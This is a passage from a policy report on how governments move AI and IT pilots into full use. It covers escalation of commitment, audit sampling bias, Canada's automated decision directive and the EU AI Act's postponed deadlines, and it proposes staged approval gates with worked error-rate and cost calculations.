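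All three programmes had several purposes, which sometimes conflicted. In one, 13 councils tested giving people a budget to buy their own social care. Researchers assigned people at random to receive either a budget or the usual services. Less than a year in, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that the budgets would become national policy. Councils then had to prepare for the rollout while explaining to people in the comparison group why they couldn't have a budget yet.

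Another programme enrolled more than 6,000 people in a randomised trial of remote health monitoring. Alongside it, the health department paid for a network that encouraged the NHS to invest in the same technology. Some interviewees said a main reason for the trial was to persuade sceptics.

There can be good reasons for a pilot to have more than one purpose. Doctors who distrust a useful technology may need a demonstration, and the councils had to learn how to calculate a budget whether or not the policy went ahead. Ettelt and colleagues also suggest that a vague purpose can help people with different aims work together. The three programmes they studied were among the better evaluated, so pilots with weaker evaluations probably mix their purposes at least as much.

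The UK government's 2003 review of pilots had already found the same confusion. It identified well over 100 pilots that were still running or had run in the previous five years, and some departments had used the word "pilot" for policies that were already fixed. After a big announcement, the momentum for a national rollout without delay or changes was "sometimes impossible to resist". Pressure to expand a popular pilot before its results were in could also come from outside government. When some areas piloted payments to teenagers who stayed in education, members of Parliament from neighbouring areas demanded the scheme too.

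A long pilot can also end without a rollout. The UK spent several years testing a wage supplement for low-paid workers without children. The evidence suggested the supplement helped some of them stay in work, but a new government preferred a minimum wage and tax credits.

Elsa's pilot looks most like a demonstration, and Robodebt's like early implementation. Smart Check's was an experiment, and it is the clearest case in the table of a project ending because of its pilot results. Universal Credit's trial was meant as early implementation but became a way to learn. Phoenix fits none of these types, since its executives cancelled the pilot.

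A team that wants to demonstrate a tool tends to choose capable sites and record what goes well. It has little reason to check whether users can open files they shouldn't see.

### Why leaders find it hard to stop

Escalation of commitment, or persisting with a failing project, may help explain why nobody stopped Phoenix. In *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed IT auditors about projects that had and had not escalated. They estimated that 30% to 40% of IT projects escalate to some degree, and found that escalated projects had worse results than the others. The same auditors judged both the persistence and the results, so knowing that a project ended badly may have made them more likely to call the persistence unjustified.

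A project may go ahead despite bad news because staff hide the news from their superiors or because superiors discount it. Both happened with Phoenix. Its executives didn't consider an outside warning before the launch and then told the deputy minister that everything was ready.

Keil and colleagues compared four explanations of why people persist:

- They want to justify their earlier decision to themselves and to others.
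- They would rather risk a larger loss than accept a certain one.
- They know more than their superiors and protect their own careers.
- They push harder as the end of the project comes into sight.

The last explanation best separated the two groups, correctly classifying more than 70% of the projects in each. It fits Phoenix, whose executives cancelled the pilot eight months before the launch. The first explanation applies most directly to leaders who have announced a success, because stopping would mean publicly admitting they were wrong. It is contested, since some later experiments failed to reproduce the effect.

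Optimism can have a similar result. Sleesman and colleagues reviewed research on escalation and found that positive thinking encouraged it in many settings. Before outsiders called for a pause, reviewers of Universal Credit had noticed a habit of reporting good news.

Other cases show that leaders can stop AI projects. The Amsterdam politician responsible for Smart Check ended it once he had its results, and a British minister closed four tools he had called successful.

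Escalation is also a weak explanation for why agencies scale cheap chatbots. A one-dollar licence leaves little money to write off, and an agency can start using a chatbot without first completing a long project. It may then keep the chatbot because staff depend on it, even if nobody is defending a past mistake. With Elsa, escalation could at most help explain what came after the launch, such as the regulator adding AI agents months after employees reported that the tool invented studies. Even then, the regulator may simply have believed the tool was improving.

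### Credit at the launch and blame years later

A minister can gain political credit on the day a programme launches, but it may take years to find out whether the programme met its aims or harmed anyone. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, describes a framework by the political scientists Marsh and McConnell that separates success in making a policy, achieving its aims and gaining political support.

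The people who launched a system may have left by then. Elsa's commissioner and both of its coordinators left within about 14 months of its launch. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt in 2015. A different minister was in charge two years later, when families linked deaths to the scheme.

Blame does not always fall on successors. In 2026 Australia's anti-corruption commission made findings against two officials who had worked on Robodebt or defended it in its early years. Those findings came 11 years after the scheme was approved, so the prospect of blame may have had little influence on that decision. Smart Check is an exception, because the same politician was responsible during the pilot and when the results came in.

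Fear of blame can also cause delay, as British advocates of faster adoption argue. Both effects can exist in the same government. A minister who expects to move on within two years has reason to hurry, while a security officer who must sign the approval and will still be in the job has reason to wait. The result depends on which of them decides. The cases suggest this explanation but aren't enough to test it, because they contain little direct evidence of what consequences officials expected for themselves.

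### Why these cases cannot show how common the problem is

Auditors and reporters usually look where they expect trouble. Suppose governments expand 1,000 AI systems and 50 of them lack an important safeguard. If auditors follow up complaints and examine 20 systems, including 15 of those 50, then 75% of the audited systems have the problem, compared with 5% of all systems.

Looking only at failures can also mislead people about causes. If nearly all pilots use volunteers, nearly all expansions will have started with volunteers, whether they failed or succeeded. Research on escalation has the same limit when it starts from known failures. It can explain how projects persist, but not how often they do. *Rethinking Project Escalation* (Berente, Salge and colleagues, 2022), for example, studied 15 published cases of large IT projects in trouble and found that decision-makers drew on different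 accepted reasons for continuing at different stages.

These cases may also underrepresent failures. Keil and colleagues describe a long-standing disagreement over whether famous software failures are rare exceptions or the visible part of a larger problem, since organisations don't advertise their failures. A chatbot's errors may be even harder to see if nobody records which documents it helped to write. Auditors are also unlikely to examine pilots that ended quietly because a safeguard was missing.

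Some of the evidence is less selective. Inspectors at Agriculture looked at every AI use that the department listed as operational, and nearly all the British government bodies that the National Audit Office surveyed replied. Both reviews found that missing safeguards were common. But neither recorded whether a successful pilot had come first, so they can't show that success was the cause.

### What a fair sample would look like

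The study of city letters is a good model because its researchers followed up trials whether or not they succeeded or led to anything. For AI, researchers could list every pilot that a group of agencies started in a given year, using purchasing records as well as public inventories because the inventories miss some tools. They would draw a random sample from this list, with extra pilots of uses that affect people's rights or safety. They would also need a sample of systems that agencies deployed without a pilot.

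For each system, researchers would record the pilot's result, the date of the decision to expand, who made it and which safeguards existed that day. They would then follow all the systems for several years, including those that stalled, and check a sample of outputs for harm instead of waiting for complaints.

If success causes the gap between expansion and safeguards, we would expect agencies to expand successful pilots more often than poor ones, and with fewer safeguards in place. If orders, prices or easy availability cause it, the gap should be about as large after a poor pilot or no pilot at all.

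Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose safeguards were missing in 50% of expansions after a successful pilot and in 30% of expansions after a weak one. Researchers would need about 93 expansions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If agencies expanded 27% of their pilots, the rate at which the cities adopted their messages, researchers would have to follow roughly 700 pilots to get that many expansions.

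The US inventory lists more than 3,600 AI uses and might supply enough cases. It leaves out many of the dates, so researchers would have to get those from the agencies.

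## Which conditions for expansion would work

Until someone runs such a study, governments have to base their rules on the cases they know. Canada already requires departments to assess a system before they use it. The European Union has passed similar duties that do not apply yet, and British auditors have published questions for public bodies to ask about their own AI.

### Canada's assessment before launch

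Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it puts an automated system into production. The directive took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. The official in charge of the programme answers a questionnaire, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The 2023 text of the directive set these requirements for each level:

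| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely effect on people | Little or none | Moderate and short-term | High and hard to reverse | Very high and irreversible |
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| A human must make the final decision | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who approves the launch | No special approval | No special approval | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

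According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department must publish the experts' review or a plain summary of it before launching a system at Level II or above. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, listed the timing of publication among the directive's problems. Amendments in 2023 then required publication before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

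Canada's rules on pilots are stricter than those in the US memorandum M-25-21. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a pilot as a production system if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, so the assessment has to come first. The directive also covers systems that only give an officer a score or a summary. A US agency can avoid the minimum practices by arguing that an output is not a principal basis for a decision, but a Canadian department could not use that argument to avoid the directive.

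The invented benefits office would have to check exactly what its letter assistant does to know whether the directive applies. The directive does not cover drafting documents if this does not affect anyone's rights, but it would apply if the assistant also summarised claimants' files for the officers who decide their claims. The directive also covers systems that do not use AI. It exempts simple calculations that follow the law, but it would probably have covered Robodebt's averaging, which replaced officers' enquiries with an assumption not set out in any law.

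The directive covers about 97 institutions. It does not cover the tax agency, the armed forces or national security systems. A department can also ask a central review board for an exception after the senior official responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer have approved the request.

There is little evidence on compliance. Researchers writing in Western News (2024) found only 18 published assessments in April 2024, five years after the directive took effect. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 by August. In November 2025 the government released its first register of federal AI, which listed 409 systems at 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the systems, about 160, were in production.

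Dividing 22 by 160 would not give a compliance rate, because the two counts are more than a year apart and many registered systems, such as legal research tools, may never contribute to a decision about a client. But officials evidently had doubts about compliance too, since one goal of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was to "increase and verify" it. The review proposed that the senior official responsible for each system send the secretariat a signed summary before launch, confirming that the system met the requirements. The signature would show who had vouched for the system, but that person would still be the one running the programme.

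Some departments have followed the rule even for early projects. The Open Government Portal has a February 2024 assessment of a proposed pilot of Knockri, a staffing tool. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which launched Phoenix, published one there that April for an AI assistant meant to clear its backlog of pay cases. The law professor Teresa Scassa suggests linking the register to the available assessments, noting that they are meant to be on the portal "(and some are)" (Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*). The links would show which systems have no published assessment. A new count would also be a fairer test now, because existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply (*SCITUS*, 2026).

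### The European Union's later deadlines

The EU's AI Act places duties on public bodies that use "high-risk" AI. The category includes uses in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Before first using such a system, a public body must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. While using it, the body must monitor its performance and have competent people oversee it. An authority that develops such a system and puts it into service under its own name also has the heavier duties of a provider.

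The Dutch government has tried out a similar rights assessment. Its report on the trial (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) recommended better coordination between public bodies, especially municipalities that use the same algorithm, and a clearer explanation of how the assessment relates to the others officials must complete.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them and entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, according to Cooley. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising and certifying systems. The dates now in force come from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026):

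| High-risk AI | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone systems for public authorities, in use before December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a substantial modification |
| Parts of certain large EU databases | 31 December 2030 |

A welfare office that introduces a high-risk tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. If it waited until mid-December, they would apply at once. The extra time means authorities don't have to switch off services people depend on, but it gives them a reason to rush launches just before the deadline.

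Adding users may not end the extra time. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Giving the same tool to 400 times as many staff for the same purpose might not qualify. The Act is stricter about pilots, because its exemption for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

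### The British guide for audit committees

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (May 2026) warns of "pilots drifting into live use without proper controls" and suggests questions for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies. The questions about pilots include whether anyone can see all the AI on trial across the organisation, and how managers will decide whether to stop, expand or redesign each pilot. Those about expansion include whether managers have planned and paid for testing, and whether they have considered the effects on work outside the pilot. For the benefits office, that would include the appeals team's workload.

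The guide is advisory and does not require a pilot to pass a check before expanding. It includes no minimum result and no instructions for what a committee should do about a bad answer. It draws on the audit office's earlier findings about digital programmes, but includes no evidence that asking its questions has prevented a failure.

### Eight conditions for a stricter gate

The cases suggest eight conditions for expansion. No study has tested them together, and the support for each one varies:

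| Condition | Who signs | Case it would most likely have changed | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot permission that expires | Chief AI officer | The US immigration licence plate tool that became a pilot again | Reasoned proposal |
| Caps on users, data and powers, enforced in software | Security officer | Elsa, when it gained access to merged company data | Some evidence, from Universal Credit |
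| A minimum mark on each safeguard | Testers outside the project | Ontario's AI scribes | Arithmetic proves the flaw in pooled marks; the benefit is a reasoned proposal |
| Approval by someone not responsible for delivery | An official outside the programme's chain of command | Phoenix | Some evidence from Universal Credit, but Amsterdam's is mixed |
| Money or licences released only on passing | Finance officer | The one-dollar licences | Some evidence for money, from Universal Credit; licences are a reasoned proposal |
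| A rehearsed shutdown | Head of the service | Phoenix | Reasoned proposal |
| Publication before expansion | Agency head | Elsa | In force in Canada, with unknown effect |
| A fresh check when the model or its powers change | Testers and the independent approver | Elsa's agents | Partly in force in Canada, with unknown effect |

Permission to run a pilot should state an end date, the maximum number of staff who can use the tool and of people it can affect, and the question the pilot is meant to answer. The accounts should stop working on the end date unless the chief AI officer renews them and publishes the reason, and only one renewal should be allowed. An agency that does nothing would then lose the tool, whereas under M-25-21 it can keep calling the tool a pilot. The immigration agency could still have relabelled its licence plate tool as a pilot, but only for a few months and a limited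 number of cars.

Limits written in a policy depend on people remembering them, but software can block a 51st account, a file from a second office or a letter that nobody has approved. Elsa had a crude limit of this kind until the drug regulator connected it to the agency's merged data. Universal Credit is the closest thing to a test, because the Cabinet Office approved only enough equipment for the trial. But that is one case, and the limit was on hardware rather than software.

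A separate minimum mark for each area would prevent a strong result in one from making up for a failure in another. Testers would mark accuracy, containment, access control and the accountability record, and failing any one of them would stop the expansion. Ontario added its marks together, so a bidder could pass with zero for accuracy. Separate minimums could have excluded some of the 20 approved suppliers, depending on how high the province set them.

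An independent approver needs the raw test results and the freedom to question staff without going through their managers. Phoenix had an outside review, but the project's executives approved the list of interviewees. Canada's peer review is a weaker version of this condition because the reviewers advise but do not approve.

Independent reviewers do not always make good decisions. Officials outside the department forced the pause in Universal Credit, but several reviewers approved Smart Check before its live pilot, and the politician responsible for the project ended it. He had the pilot's results, which the reviewers had lacked, so the quality of the evidence may matter as much as the reviewer's independence.

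Withholding money works only if the next stage needs funding. If a licence costs one dollar, the agency has to withhold user accounts instead. Controlling accounts would also help with tools that staff can adopt in minutes. The US Agriculture Department already required security approval, yet 73 AI uses ran without it. If its network had blocked unapproved tools, offices would have had to seek approval first. Finance ministries could also refuse to count a system's savings in the budget until the system has passed its checks. Australia did not do this with Robodebt, nor did Canada with Phoenix.

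To rehearse a shutdown, staff turn the system off on an ordinary working day, do the work another way, and trace and correct some deliberately faulty outputs. The head of the service signs off because she would be in charge of a real shutdown. Phoenix's managers never tested their emergency plan. A rehearsal would probably have shown that they could not go back to the old system without the pay advisers who later left, but it would have had to take place before they did.

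The agency should publish the pilot's size, tasks and error rate, along with the name of each person who signed and the date. The date is needed because the US inventory shows whether an assessment is finished but not when. Under this rule, the drug regulator would have had to give Elsa's error rate or admit that it had not measured one. Either answer would have helped staff decide how far to trust the tool.

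Canada's guide has a workable rule for which changes need a new assessment. Better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients or a new service need one, but security patches and routine maintenance do not. For a language model, the agency should run the old and new versions on the same set of past cases and keep the old one until the new one passes. Adding agents to Elsa would have required a new assessment because the agents gave it the power to act.

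The agency needs the supplier's cooperation to check changes in advance. The new US contract clause gives suppliers seven days to report a harmful change, which is too late for such a check. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that contracts require approval of model updates. They also suggest a log of each recommendation and final decision, and acceptance tests with the people who will use the system. They have not yet tried the clauses on a real purchase.

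### One assistant at 50, 2,000 and 20,000 users

The benefits office could apply these conditions to its letter assistant in three stages. Each employee still sends ten letters a day. A serious error is one that could cause a claimant to lose money or a right, such as a wrong appeal deadline.

| | 50 users | 2,000 users | 20,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters a day | 500 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
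| Highest rate of serious errors the office accepts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Faulty letters a day at that rate | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy evidence needed to start | No serious error in 300 letters drafted from old cases | At most one in 6,000 letters from the pilot | None in 30,000 letters from the second stage |
| Access evidence needed | The assistant can open only one office's files | Test accounts in every participating office fail to open other offices' files | The same test for every type of job, with someone assigned to read the logs |
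| Shutdown evidence needed | The project team can turn it off in an afternoon | The pilot office has worked without it for a day | All 2,000 users have worked without it for a day, and staff have traced a batch of planted errors |
| Who approves the stage | Chief AI officer | Independent approver | Agency head, after the independent approver signs |

The accepted error rate falls as the number of users grows, so that expansion does not increase the number of people harmed. Twenty faulty letters a day is still a lot, and the office would have to defend that figure in public.

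The quality team reads 100 letters a day, so reading 6,000 takes 60 working days, or 12 weeks. If the assistant gives a wrong deadline in one letter per thousand, the team should find about six, and the assistant has only a 2% chance of passing. With one serious error per 10,000 letters, it has an 88% chance. The test therefore blocks most bad tools and few good ones, provided the readers notice the errors.

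The office can also test its readers by mixing 50 letters with known errors into the pile. If the readers catch only 40, the true error rate is probably about a quarter higher than the rate they report.

At the second stage, reading 30,000 letters in 12 weeks would take five such quality teams. Software can compare the appeal deadline in every letter with the one in the case file, but people would still have to look for mistakes that no simple rule can find, such as a misleading explanation of why a claim failed.

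A good tool can fail at this stage by chance. If it makes an average of one serious error per 100,000 letters, the office still has a 26% chance of finding at least one in 30,000. After finding one error, the office could keep reading and accept the tool if no second error appears within about 47,000 letters in total.

For the second stage, the office should choose whole offices at random and give staff the same short training everyone else will get, because a second group of volunteers would mostly repeat the first result. If the office later wants the assistant to send letters by itself, that version should start again with 50 users, because nobody will read its drafts before they go out.

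### When a 12-week delay pays for itself

Suppose the full rollout would save $0.5 million a week. A 12-week check then costs $6 million in lost savings. Suppose also that a serious failure would cost $500 million and that the gate halves its probability. The gate prevents an expected loss of half the probability times $500 million, so it breaks even when:

chance of failure without the gate = 6 ÷ (0.5 × 500) = 2.4%

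Above 2.4%, the delay is worth its cost. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Break-even chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 12-week delay, $500 million failure, chance halved | 2.4% |
| The same, but the gate prevents only one failure in ten | 12% |
| 12-week delay, $20 million failure, chance halved | 60% |
| 12-week delay, $10 million failure, chance halved | Above 100%, so it never pays |
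| One-day delay, $10 million failure, chance halved | 2% |

The chance of a large failure is unknown because the audited cases are not a representative sample. It is also unknown how much a gate reduces that chance, so the claim that it halves it is an assumption.

Delay can cost far more than in this example. The UK department estimated that moving people to Universal Credit three months late would reduce its savings by £487 million. If a three-month gate cut the chance of failure from 10% to 5%, the failure would have to cost more than about £9.7 billion to justify the delay. Agencies can reduce the cost of delay by preparing the rollout during testing.

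The calculation also leaves out the readers' wages and the good tools that a gate wrongly blocks. If the gate blocked a useful tool for a year one time in 20, the expected cost would rise by $1.3 million and the break-even chance would rise to 2.9%. Some staff would also turn to unapproved chatbots while they waited. In the gate's favor, money is a poor measure of the harm from a false debt that drives someone to despair, and claimants bear much of that harm while the agency gets the savings. A check may also find small faults that would never have become a disaster but would have annoyed thousands of people.

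The last two rows of the table support a lighter gate for low-risk tools. A department that wants software for searching parliamentary debates could confirm in a day that the tool holds no personal data, that its errors are easy to correct and that someone is responsible for it. Canada's directive follows the same principle and requires no outside review or special approval at Level I. A general office assistant needs at least one more check, because it may be able to open sensitive files even if staff mostly use it to tidy up emails.

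### How gates fail

Officials can complete an assessment without testing anything. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, found that officials often do only minimal impact assessments. One study it cites found that governments in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK tended to start assessing new regulations late in the process. These findings concern laws, health and the environment, but officials face the same temptation with AI. Canada's 2023 text requires departments to develop a process for testing for bias before launch but sets no result that a system must achieve. An approver should therefore ask for the test data as well as the completed form.

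An agency can avoid the gate by relabelling its AI system, as some US agencies may have done before the April 2026 deadline. Agencies would have less reason to do this if the old duties applied until the independent approver accepted the new label, and if they had to leave their earlier answers online.

Waivers are reasonable in an emergency but can become routine. In Canada, a central board, not the project, makes the final decision on requests for exceptions, but the country's guide does not mention publishing the exceptions or setting an end date. A better waiver would cover one condition, expire and be included in a public count. If half of all systems needed a waiver from the same condition, the condition would probably be unworkable, or agencies would have stopped taking it seriously.

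Managers can extend a pilot indefinitely, despite its end date, by restarting it under another name. They can also split an expansion into small pilots. If forty offices each run a pilot with 50 users, the tool has 2,000 users even though none of the pilots has passed the second stage. The caps should therefore apply to the combined total of an agency's pilots of the same tool.

The most ordinary failure is a shortage of reviewers. If a review takes one person four weeks, each reviewer can complete 11 a year, and a department that proposes 100 high-risk systems a year needs about nine reviewers. With three, the number the Pentagon's responsible AI division had in February 2026, 67 systems would be waiting after the first year. Managers would press for waivers, and reviewers would start to skim.

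The EU postponed its deadlines partly because the national bodies responsible for the work were not ready. A government that can't hire more reviewers can limit the number of high-risk systems it expands each year, much as the Library of Congress accepts only as many AI experiments as its staff can support.
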